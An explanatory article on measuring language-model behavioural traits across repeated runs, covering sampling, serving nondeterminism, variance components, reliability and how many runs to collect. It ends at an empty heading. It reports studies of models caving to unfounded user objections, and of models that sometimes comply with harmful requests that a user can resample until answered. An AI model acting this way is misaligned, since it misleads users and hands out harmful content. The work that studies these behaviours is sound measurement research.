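# Measuring behavioural traits in language models whose responses vary: repeated observations and task-specific profiles

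## What is a behavioural trait score, and why does it vary from run to run?

A behavioural trait of a language model is a tendency to act in a certain way that recurs across occasions and tasks and differs between models. One much-studied example is the tendency to give way when a user disagrees, which researchers usually call sycophancy. To measure it, a researcher scripts a short conversation in which the model answers a factual question correctly and the user objects without offering evidence. The researcher then records whether the model keeps its answer.

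Suppose the researcher runs this conversation ten times with the same model, question and objection, and the model gives way in six of them. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, drawing 20 completions for every question and recording the proportion in which the model gave way.

Each of the ten conversations is a *run*, meaning one independent response from the model (or, for an agent that uses tools, one whole trajectory of actions). The *axis* is the single dimension being scored, here the model's readiness to give way. Each run yields an *observation*, which is 1 if the model gave way and 0 if it held. The ten observations average 0.6, and their spread around that average is the *response variance*. A *single-shot assessment* would have stopped after the first conversation and recorded a 1 or a 0.

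In practice, it matters that repeat runs are fresh rather than cached. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had models grade other models' answers several times, but at first 99.8% of the repeat gradings were byte-identical copies from a cache, which made the graders look perfectly consistent until he noticed.

A *task domain* is a class of tasks that a researcher treats alike, such as answering trivia or giving medical advice. The 0.6 comes from a single trivia question, so it doesn't show whether the same model would give way as often over a drug dose. *Reliability* is the share of variance in scores that reflects stable differences between models rather than measurement error. Reliability would be high if the researcher tested twenty models twice and found much the same gaps between them both times. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the 0.6 as readiness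 to give way and using it to predict what the model will do elsewhere. If a model just copied whatever answer appeared last in the conversation, its score would be highly repeatable but would not measure readiness to give way.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, turned the definition of a trait into a filter. They began with 318 candidate features of how agents act and write, taken from recorded trajectories of 80 models. A feature survived only if it met three conditions:

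- its averages within a task agreed between random halves of the trajectories (a corrected correlation of at least 0.7);
- it ordered the models similarly from task to task (an average correlation of at least 0.3);
- at least a tenth of its remaining variance lay between models.

Only 79 features passed, a quarter of the candidates, even though the thresholds for agreement across tasks and for differences between models are fairly lenient. This suggests that much of what looks like a model's style is specific to particular runs or tasks.

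### What the score belongs to

The 0.6 describes both the trained weights and the conditions under which they were tested. *MTI* (Jeong, 2026) splits an agent into a core (architecture and weights) and a shell (system prompt, temperature, available tools, conversation history), and measures the two together. On this view, adding "stand by your answers unless the user gives evidence" to the system prompt creates a different agent. A trait score should therefore be reported with the model, system prompt, sampling settings and tool environment that produced it.

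Researchers have tried two ways to study the core alone. Jeong gave ten small models a minimal shell, with the default system prompt and temperature zero. This makes the models comparable, but only under one of many possible shells. Zhao and colleagues used trajectories from 50 different harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and feeds results back to it), estimated the average effect of each harness on each feature, and subtracted it. This works to the extent that a harness affects all models alike. If a harness makes one model bolder and another more timid, subtracting the average effect leaves that difference in the data.

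Some studies ask the model about itself instead of observing its behaviour. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave models the Big Five Inventory, a human personality questionnaire of 44 statements to rate from 1 to 5. The resulting score measures how a model describes itself, whereas the 0.6 measures what a model did when a user objected. The two can differ. Across models, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between self-reported extraversion and a factor they named "energetic". They built that factor from word counts, so the low correlation may be partly due to a poor match between the two concepts rather than inaccurate self-description. Either way, a questionnaire score is weak evidence of how a model behaves, but it is still useful evidence about measurement, because questionnaire scores also change with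 wording and order.

### Where the variation comes from

**Token sampling.** A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the decoder turns these into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here T is the temperature, and the decoder draws the next token at random from the resulting distribution. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token. At a temperature of zero, the decoder always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding.

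Suppose the reply in the opening case depends on one token, which at temperature 1 begins a retreat with probability 0.6 and a defence with probability 0.4. The chance of a retreat rises to 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 0.98 at 0.1, and at zero the model retreats every time. So temperature changes the score as well as its spread. Gupta and colleagues make the same point with a model that retreats on 20% of draws, which will usually score 0% under greedy decoding because its most likely reply is to hold its position. A score at temperature zero therefore does not quite measure how often users will see the model retreat.

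The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so a run is repeatable in principle. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that this requires the same weights, context, decoding procedure, generator state and numerical environment. Under those conditions, ten runs from one seed produce identical output, so a researcher who wants to measure variation between runs has to vary the seed.

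Responses often vary even at temperature zero, where no random draw is left, because of numerical effects in serving. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. The clearest demonstration of this cause is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. The company's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

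Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Other users' traffic therefore changes the last digits of the token scores, and when two tokens are nearly tied, those digits determine which one is chosen. Thinking Machines then rewrote the low-level routines to keep the order of addition the same at every batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical.

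Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, had earlier attributed the problem to parallel threads executing in varying order. Thinking Machines disputes that explanation because repeating one matrix multiplication on a busy graphics processor gives the same bits every time. Yuan and colleagues' measurements don't depend on which explanation is right. They ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. The study measured ability rather than behavioural traits, and the two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points, so 9 points is probably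 near the top of the range to expect.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's next-token choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The leading token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (about 0.2%), always where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. One changed token can alter everything generated after it. In their generation tests on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed in at least one place between the two batch sizes before they applied their remedy. The effect disappeared at some text lengths, so a researcher who tested only at one of those lengths would wrongly conclude that the setup was deterministic.

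Replies can differ in wording but not in behaviour, and ten differently worded replies may all hold to the answer. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested the trait from the opening case in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They gave open models trivia questions followed by a user's objection, all with greedy decoding. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed roughly one label in ten. Deliberately changing the number format is a bigger disturbance than ordinary server traffic, but the result shows that rounding can affect behaviour as well as phrasing.

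A model may respond differently to two wordings of the same doubt, such as "Are you certain about that?" and "That doesn't sound right to me", so Aamir and Bin Adil wrote five paraphrases of each type of objection. They had earlier used a single wording of each type and reported a contrast between objection types for a small Llama model, but they did not find that contrast when they used the paraphrases.

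Other edits change the content of the pressure as well as its form. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed their answers in 4–11% of cases after a neutral "Are you sure?" and in 15–34% after an explicit false claim. Gupta and colleagues found that an objection that names a particular wrong answer draws 14 to 50 percentage points more agreement than one that only expresses doubt, depending on the model and setting. When they moved the instruction about answer format from the objection into the question, caving rose by 19 points in one model and fell by about 8 in another on the same 36 questions. Because the two models shifted in opposite directions, an edit like this could reverse their order.

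Prompt wording can obscure the differences between models that a study sets out to measure. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, in five prompt formats. Of the variance between models in how they ranked the outcomes, 87.6% depended on the format and 12.4% was consistent across formats. These percentages shouldn't be assumed to apply to other traits, because only five of the eight models gave enough usable answers for the analysis, and stated preferences may be more sensitive to format than behaviour under pressure is.

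Item order affects scores when items share a conversation, because earlier questions and answers become part of the prompt for later ones. Tosato and colleagues ran their questionnaires in 250 shuffled orders at temperature zero, and even models with more than 400 billion parameters showed standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Starting each item in a new conversation, as in the opening case, removes this source of variation.

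The same model under the same kind of pressure can behave quite differently on different tasks. Without any added format instruction, Qwen3-4B gave in to the pressure 4.7% of the time on Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice questions and 35.6% of the time on their free-form mathematics and medical questions. The questions, the answer format and the scoring all changed together, so we can't tell which of them caused the difference. For agents, the task itself may also change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed doesn't stop a webpage or a database row from changing.

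A scorer has to decide whether a reply such as "You may be right, though I'd still lean towards Canberra" counts as giving way. A program can check multiple-choice answers exactly, but free text usually goes to a second language model acting as judge. In Aamir and Bin Adil's check, the judge agreed with a human on 81% of 200 episodes. Running the judge again on the same replies doesn't show whether it is accurate. In a pilot in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), the repeat scores were identical, and they would have been identical however bad the judge was.

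### The score as a sum

Statisticians handle several sources of variation at once by writing each observation as a sum:

score = overall mean + model + task + model-by-task interaction + run error

The score for model m on task t in run r is X(m,t,r) = μ + M(m) + T(t) + MT(m,t) + E(m,t,r). For example, suppose the model's true rate of giving way on this question is 0.6, and the researcher has also tested many other models and questions. The values below are invented to fit this example.

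| Term | Value | Meaning in the opening case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall mean | 0.40 | How often models give way, averaged over all models and questions |
| Model | +0.10 | This model gives way more than the average model does, across all questions |
| Task | +0.05 | This question draws more giving way than the average question does, across all models |
| Model-by-task interaction | +0.05 | This model gives way on this question more often than its general readiness and the question's general difficulty would predict |
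| Run error | +0.40 or −0.60 | The remainder in one conversation: +0.40 if the model gave way, −0.60 if it held |

The first four terms add up to 0.60, and the run errors cancel over the ten conversations (six errors of +0.40 and four of −0.60). The trait is the model term, +0.10. Ten runs of one question on one model give only the 0.60 total, and separating it into its terms requires data from other models and other questions.

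Some sources of variation can contribute to more than one term. Random draws and server traffic change from run to run, so they go into run error. The effect of wording also goes into run error if the researcher uses a new paraphrase for each conversation. If all ten conversations use the same sentence, the effect goes into the task and interaction terms instead, where it looks like a property of the question. An erratic judge adds run error, but if a judge consistently misreads one model's polite hedging as surrender, the mistake adds to that model's own term and can't be distinguished from a trait.

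Zhao and colleagues use a similar sum, with a separate term for the harness but none for the interaction, which they leave in the remainder and check with their test of agreement across tasks. The sum is also an approximation for yes-or-no scores, because run error can't have the same variance for every model. The variance is 0.24 when a model gives way 60% of the time, 0.09 at 90% and 0 at 100%.

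Over many models, tasks and runs, each term other than the mean has its own variance, called a *variance component*. If the terms are independent, the components add up to the total variance of the scores. Reliability compares the model component with the other components that interfere with the comparison a researcher wants to make, and the generalizability coefficient does this for averages over stated numbers of tasks and runs. With only one run for each model on each task, the interaction and the run error can't be estimated separately. Anand, who works with a longer sum that includes the judge, says of the same problem that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor", and he collected three repeats of every judgment.

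## How far can a single run mislead?

Suppose one model gives way on a question with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. A researcher who runs each model once will get one of these results:

- The first model gives way and the second holds, so the researcher ranks them correctly. The probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.
- Both give way or both hold, which is a tie. The probability is (0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.6) = 48%.
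- The first model holds and the second gives way, so the researcher ranks them the wrong way round. The probability is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

When the two runs on a single question differ, they give the wrong order 31% of the time (16 out of 52). If the researcher asked 100 questions with the same probabilities, running each once, the chance of an overall tie or reversal would be about 0.2%.

In practice, the ranking of two models can reverse between runs. *When Elo Lies* (2026) tested models three times on the same programming-contest problems and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. MiniMax-M2 led DeepSeek v3.1 by 1832 to 1365 in the first run but trailed it by 1483 to 1580 in the third. Kimi K2, by contrast, stayed between 1919 and 1948. These ratings measure ability, but similar reversals can happen with any score that depends on a few uncertain outcomes.

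### How often one run gives the wrong label

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied refusals of harmful requests in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model responded to each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

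Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a prompt's 20 replies that carry the most common label. For example, one request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index is 11/20 = 0.55. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts drew replies with different labels.

To find out what a single-shot assessment would miss, Larsen drew runs at random from the Llama 3.1 8B data and compared their label with the majority label over the full set. In the revised version of the paper, one run matched the majority 92.5% of the time when all four temperatures were pooled. Most evaluations use only one temperature, so the separate results are more useful:

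| Temperature | Agreement with one run per prompt | Agreement with three runs per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen generally recommends at least three runs per prompt, and ten or more for deployment decisions. In the revised version, Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at 0.3 and all five at 0.7 or 1.0 for agreement above 97% at a fixed temperature.

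These agreement rates are somewhat inflated, because Larsen compares the runs with a majority label taken from those same runs. If a model chose between two labels with equal probability, a single run would still match the majority of its five runs 69% of the time. The majority of all five runs always matches itself, so the study can't show that five runs are enough.

The majority label also doesn't show how often the model does something else. If a model refuses a prompt 14 times and complies 6 times, the label is "refuse", and a single refusal counts as a correct measurement even though the model complies 30% of the time. This matters for safety because a user can ask again. If a model complies on 10% of runs, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and prompt with at least one full compliance, and estimated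 that in 69% of them a user would get a compliant answer within five tries.

Many of the label changes between runs are fairly mild. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Some of the remaining changes come from the judge rather than the model.

### Why averages hold steady while single items flip

Larsen suggests that evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. That's plausible for individual prompts but unlikely for the overall refusal rate. Suppose a model shows the behaviour on item i with probability p(i), and its runs on different items vary independently. The standard deviation of its average over n items, from run to run, is then

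SD = √(Σ p(i)(1 − p(i))) / n

An item adds most to this when p(i) is 0.5, and nothing when p(i) is 0 or 1. In the worst case every item is a coin toss and the standard deviation is 0.5/√n. For Larsen's 876 prompts that is only 1.7 percentage points. The worst case for other test sizes is as follows:

| Items, one run each | SD of one model's score | SD of the gap between two models |
| --- | --- | --- |
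| 1 | 50 points | 71 points |
| 30 | 9.1 points | 12.9 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 12,000 | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |

Singh and Vempati (2026) provide a good test of this arithmetic in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*. In their benchmark, models write commands and configuration files for particle-physics software, and a program scores the results, so the scoring adds no noise. They ran 31 tasks five times on ten deployments (a deployment is a model served in a particular way). On the 28 tasks of the main suite, the mean score varied little, with a standard deviation over the five repeats that averaged 0.0126 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet 49 of the 280 deployment–task pairs (17.5%) passed in some repeats and failed in others.

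The two results are compatible. If 17.5% of 28 tasks are uncertain, each deployment has about five such tasks. The number of heads in five coin tosses has a standard deviation of 1.1, close to the 0.94 observed for the number of passes. Usually one task changes from fail to pass while another changes from pass to fail, so the total stays about the same. The mean score is steadier still because the scorer gives partial credit, so a single wrong field can turn a pass into a failure without lowering the score much.

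Even so, one run can't separate models whose totals are close. Llama 3.3 70B passed 14 tasks when Singh and Vempati ran it locally and 16 through a hosted service. In five more local runs, it passed between 13 and 16 tasks, so at least one matched the hosted score. Singh and Vempati conclude that a difference of one or two passes doesn't establish a ranking.

Other benchmarks show a similar pattern. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, ran every benchmark three times and found that almost 90% of results varied by less than one point. The most variable benchmark had only 100 questions, and its standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. Agents' scores on long tasks vary noticeably even on larger tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that across 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, the success rate from a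 single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points, which could result from chance variation in a single run.

### Reordering a questionnaire is different from repeating it

PERSIST, the questionnaire study by Tosato and colleagues, is much larger than Larsen's. As published at the AAAI conference in 2026, it covers 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters and more than 2 million responses. (The methods section lists 29 models, including two closed Claude models that took only the reasoning test.)

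Even the largest models' answers had a standard deviation above 0.3. A model would have a standard deviation of 0.3 if it answered "4" to a statement in nine question orders out of ten and "5" in the other. The figure is an average, so answers to some statements vary more. Variation of this size matters when models differ by only a few tenths of a point.

But this spread comes from shuffling the questions at temperature zero, not from random variation between identical runs. If Tosato and colleagues had repeated one order 250 times, they would have seen far less variation, and perhaps none. Giving the questionnaire once can therefore mislead in a way that exact repeats won't reveal.

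Tosato and colleagues also found that two changes can make a model's answers vary more, though one might expect them to steady it. The first is reasoning. Answers varied more when Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models reasoned before answering, and when OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used higher reasoning effort. The researchers attribute this to the model writing a different justification each time, which leads to different answers. In most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models, reasoning also raised the probability the model assigned to its answer, so a confident answer in one run is poor evidence that the next run will give the same answer. The experiment used temperature 0.6 and shuffled the questions, so its results combine random variation between runs with the effect of question order.

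Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation increased variation in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and reduced it in the four larger ones. Tosato and colleagues used paraphrased questions for this comparison, so the variation reflects sensitivity to wording and context as well as run-to-run noise.

Studies that simply repeat a questionnaire tend to find more stability. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured models' personality scores five times under neutral conditions and found very little variation. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had six models play patients and fill in a clinical questionnaire in 50 independent conversations. For five of the six, the standard deviation was only 2–4% of the mean score, and 30% of the combinations of question and condition produced the same answer all 50 times. A detailed role may narrow the range of answers,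 so this result might not apply to a model's default behaviour.

A model's self-description can stay stable while its behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing a strongly marked persona rated themselves almost the same at turns 6 and 18 of a conversation, but observers rated them as showing the persona less strongly at turn 18.

### Some newer models barely vary on a simple choice

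Larsen's models were small, and larger recent ones may vary less. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens, an invented currency, and a 50% chance of nothing. They varied the sure payment from 5 to 15 tokens and presented each of the eleven choices 50 times at temperature 1.0. They used the answers to estimate each model's certainty equivalent, the sure payment it treats as equal in value to the gamble. A model that chooses only by average payoff has a certainty equivalent of about 10.

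They define "sampling stability" as the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent:

| Model | Standard deviation, in tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 |

Despite the name of the metric, a higher number means a less stable model. The paper's results section gets the table's scale backwards and describes Claude Opus 5 as "substantially more stable than the other models". A later section correctly describes the other three as near-perfectly stable.

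For Gemini 3.8 Flash, one pass through the eleven choices would have been nearly as informative as fifty. For Claude Opus 5, one pass could misplace the switching point, although 0.312 tokens is only about 3% of the gamble's average payoff. Showing all eleven choices together rather than separately had a larger effect, moving Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens. Repeating either version alone would not have revealed this difference.

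Mikaelson and colleagues also tested fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Variation between runs fell in almost every generation, and larger models varied less than smaller ones. This is some reason to expect lower error rates than Larsen's from a large model released in 2026. But all of these results come from one gamble, whose average payoff a model can calculate. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are steadier because they do the calculation, which gives the same answer every time. If so, the result is weak evidence of how steady they are on choices that no calculation can settle.

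### Does temperature zero solve the problem?

Some researchers use greedy decoding to avoid run noise. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a study of how test settings affect model rankings, does this and treats the answers as deterministic given the model's weights. It limits answers to eight tokens, so rounding differences have little chance to change the text. Greedy decoding also makes sense when the product uses it, or when a researcher wants to isolate some other factor, as Tosato and colleagues did with question order.

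Greedy decoding has a serious flaw as a general way of measuring traits, though. When the behaviour depends on a single token, greedy decoding in effect rounds the behaviour's probability to 0 or 1, so models that give way with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05 would both score 0%.

Rounding each probability to 0 or 1, as greedy decoding does here, can even reverse a ranking over many questions. Suppose model A gives way with probability 0.45 on every question, while model B gives way with probability 0.55 on a third of the questions and never on the rest. When users sample at temperature 1, A gives way 45% of the time and B about 18%. Under greedy decoding, A scores 0% and B scores 33%. More questions or more repeats wouldn't correct this, because the test measures something other than the rate users encounter.

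Many users see sampled output. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that reasoning models are usually more accurate above temperature zero, which is why Tosato and colleagues ran their reasoning test at 0.6. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues more broadly that deterministic inference hides the range of things a model might do. Researchers studying rare harmful behaviour need to see that range.

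Greedy decoding doesn't always remove the variation either, because of the rounding effects described earlier. In Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of prompts at temperature zero, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

Most of these differences don't affect the trait score. Llama's wording changed on more than a quarter of prompts, but a single greedy run still matched the majority label 98.7% of the time. Across Larsen's four models, an average of 7.8% of prompts received more than one label at temperature zero, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Both figures include some judge error. Temperature zero makes labels vary less between runs, but it measures the model under a setting that its users may never encounter.

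### When one run is enough

One run per item is enough when the researcher wants an average over many items and the difference of interest is several times larger than the run-to-run standard deviation. For example, according to *When LLMs get significantly worse*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran a 30-question mathematics test ten times in autumn 2025 but ran a test with more than 12,000 questions only once. In the worst case, run-to-run noise could move a single score by about 9 points on the short test and about half a point on the long one.

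A single run can also be enough for one item if the model does the same thing nearly every time under the settings of interest, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did with the gamble. But the researcher can't tell this from one run, and so needs a small pilot with repeats. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) suggests two or three runs for single-turn coding tasks.

One run is not enough to show how a model handles a particular borderline prompt, or to rule out rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful on 1% of runs, a test of 100 prompts with one run each will miss it 37% of the time.

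The formula above assumes that outcomes on different items vary independently, but they may not when the items share a conversation. In a 44-statement questionnaire, an early answer can shift many later ones. The 44 answers may then carry much less information than answers from 44 separate conversations, which would make a single run less precise than one would expect from its length.

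## What do repeated runs on each axis correct, and how many are needed?

Averaging several runs of the same prompt reduces only run error. If a model gives in unusually often on one trivia question, a thousand runs will measure that tendency precisely but won't remove it from the score.

### How the error shrinks

Suppose a single run's score has standard deviation σ around the model's long-run average for the prompt. If the runs are independent, their variances add, so the sum of n scores has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The square root of this is the standard error of the average:

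SE = σ/√n

The standard error is the typical distance between the average of n runs and the average that endless runs would give. With more than a few dozen runs, there is usually about a 95% chance that the two averages are within two standard errors of each other.

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*. They calculated that after 32 runs of every problem on a 30-problem mathematics test (960 runs in all), the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B was still uncertain by ±1.85 percentage points.

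*Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) directly checks the formula. The researchers had a model assess one image 5,000 times, then averaged random subsets of the results. The spread of the averages fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They settled on 50 runs per image because the curve looked nearly flat from there on. But the curve has no natural stopping point, because going from 50 runs to 200 halves the error, just as going from 5 to 20 does. It is better to choose an acceptable error first and then calculate n.

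For a yes-or-no behaviour with true rate p, the variance of one run is p(1 − p), so

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n), and therefore n = p(1 − p)/SE²

| True rate | Runs for a standard error of 0.05 | Runs for a standard error of 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 100 | 625 |
| 0.70 | 84 | 525 |
| 0.90 | 36 | 225 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 119 |

The required number of runs can therefore differ fivefold between two axes of the same model. If a researcher uses 19 runs on every axis, an axis with a true rate of 0.5 gets a standard error of 0.11, which is too large for most purposes. With 100 runs on every axis, the axis with a true rate of 0.95 gets 81 more runs than the target requires.

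Comparing two models takes more runs, because both scores contain error. If one model gives way 45% of the time and another 55%, it takes about 390 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, simulated a similar problem for counts of the brands that models recommend. Five runs per condition detected a large difference only 15–19% of the time, and reaching 80% took 15 to 25 runs.

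Larsen recommends far fewer runs, such as one at temperature zero and ten when pooling results across temperatures, because Larsen wanted only the most common label for each prompt. Finding that label takes fewer runs than estimating how often a model does something.

### Dividing a fixed number of runs

Suppose a researcher can afford 100 runs in total, and the model gives way to objections at a true rate of 0.5 and refuses harmful requests at a true rate of 0.95. There are at least three reasonable ways to divide the runs:

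| Runs on giving way / refusing | SE for giving way | SE for refusing | SE for the average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 / 50 | 0.071 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| 84 / 16 | 0.055 | 0.054 | 0.039 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.036 |

The 84/16 split gives both axes the same precision. Equal precision requires p(1 − p)/n to be the same on both axes, so the runs must be proportional to the variances, 0.25 and 0.0475.

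The 70/30 split gives the most precise average. If an axis has n runs with standard deviation σ, one more run lowers the variance of its score by σ²/n − σ²/(n + 1), which is roughly σ²/n². Each new run should go to the axis where this reduction is larger, until the reductions are equal. They are equal when σ/n is the same on both axes, so the number of runs on each axis must be proportional to its standard deviation, 0.5 for one and 0.22 for the other. This method is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

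The two rules differ because an average can be precise even when its component scores have unequal errors. Moving from 70/30 to 84/16 makes the noisier score slightly more precise but the steadier score much less precise, so the average becomes less precise. Apart from rounding to whole runs, an 84/16 split gives exactly as precise an average as a 50/50 split.

A behavioural profile reports each axis separately, and an average of a model's deference and its refusal rate would rarely be useful. So it usually makes sense to allocate runs between axes in proportion to variance. Within an axis, the score is normally an average over many prompts, so Neyman allocation is the better rule for dividing runs among the prompts.

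*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses the variance rule to keep the largest error on any item as small as possible. Its algorithm gives each new query to the item with the highest σ²/n. Since σ is unknown in practice, the algorithm first queries every item a few times, then uses a cautious upper estimate of each variance. On scores from a judge model, it matched the worst-case error of the closest practical alternatives with almost half as many queries. The same arithmetic applies to behaviour scores, though the saving will depend on how much the axes differ in variance.

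*Position* (2025) proposes dividing runs among prompts in two steps. The researcher runs every question a few times to estimate its standard deviation, then divides the remaining runs in proportion to those estimates. Shen and colleagues tested a refined version of this method. They collected 1,024 responses to each of 1,418 problems from six Qwen models, then used the success rates to compare ways of allocating a smaller number of runs. Compared with equal allocation, their method reduced the variance of the average score by 12.8% at 8 runs per task and 33.6% at 64.

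These gains are fairly modest. A 12.8% fall in variance makes the standard error only about 7% smaller, and at 8 runs per task the method took longer than adding runs to an equal allocation. An allocation based on the true success rates would have cut the variance by about 60%, so most of the potential gain is lost because a pilot can't measure each task's variance well. The experiment also tested abilities rather than traits. A trait study with a budget of five or ten runs per prompt loses little by giving every prompt the same number.

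### From standard error to reliability

Whether a standard error is small enough depends on how much models differ. An error of 0.05 does little harm if models' rates range from 0.1 to 0.9, but makes the scores nearly useless if every model falls between 0.48 and 0.52. Reliability takes both quantities into account. If V is the variance of true scores between models and E is the variance of run error, the reliability of a single run is r = V/(V + E). Averaging n runs divides E by n, and rearranging gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

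reliability with n runs = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose a single run has a reliability of 0.3, so 70% of the variance between scores is run error. With five runs, the reliability is (5 × 0.3)/(1 + 4 × 0.3) = 1.5/2.2 = 0.68. With ten, it is 3/3.7 = 0.81. It takes 20 runs to reach 0.90 and 50 to reach 0.96, so early repeats improve reliability much more than later ones.

All the runs use the same prompts, so V includes any model-by-task interaction on those prompts. A reliability of 0.81 therefore means that repeating the test on the same prompts would rank the models in much the same order. A different set of prompts might rank them differently, so whether to add runs or tasks is a separate question.

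Solving the formula for n gives the number of runs needed to reach a target reliability. For a target of 0.80, n = 4E/V. If a single run has a reliability of 0.3, this gives 4 × 0.7/0.3 = 9.3, so ten runs are needed. Żatuchin recommends estimating E and V from a pilot and then applying this rule.

The number of runs needed varies widely within Żatuchin's own data. In a study with 250 distinct questions, the reliability of the number of brands in an answer was 0.96 at five runs, and one or two runs were enough for 0.80. With five versions of a single question about gifts, the reliability at five runs was 0.27. This is mainly because 250 different questions draw very different numbers of brands, so run error is small by comparison, whereas five versions of one question draw similar numbers. Taken at face value, the 0.27 implies that reaching 0.80 would take about 54 runs. But its 95% interval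 runs from 0.00 to 0.52, so the number needed could be as low as 19 and has no upper limit.

The first version of Żatuchin's paper recommended fixed numbers of runs for different purposes. Żatuchin withdrew these recommendations after finding that the figures behind them came from a synthetic data generator in the analysis notebook rather than from the study. The study's data come from his own research group, and he is affiliated with a company that sells a product using the protocol. The withdrawal is still good evidence against copying a run count from another study, because the corrected data gave very different answers for two sets of questions.

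When an axis averages over many prompts, a related comparison shows when repeats stop being worthwhile. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a rule used with Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework. The researcher runs 100 randomly chosen items ten times each, then calculates the average variance between runs of the same item (within-item variance) and the variance between the items' mean scores (between-item variance). If the within-item variance divided by the number of runs is much smaller than the between-item variance, further repeats will hardly improve the overall average. For example, if the within-item variance is 0.10 and the between-item variance is 0.08, dividing the former by ten runs gives 0.01, which is well below 0.08, so money is better spent on new prompts than on an eleventh run.

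### Why better reliability raises correlations

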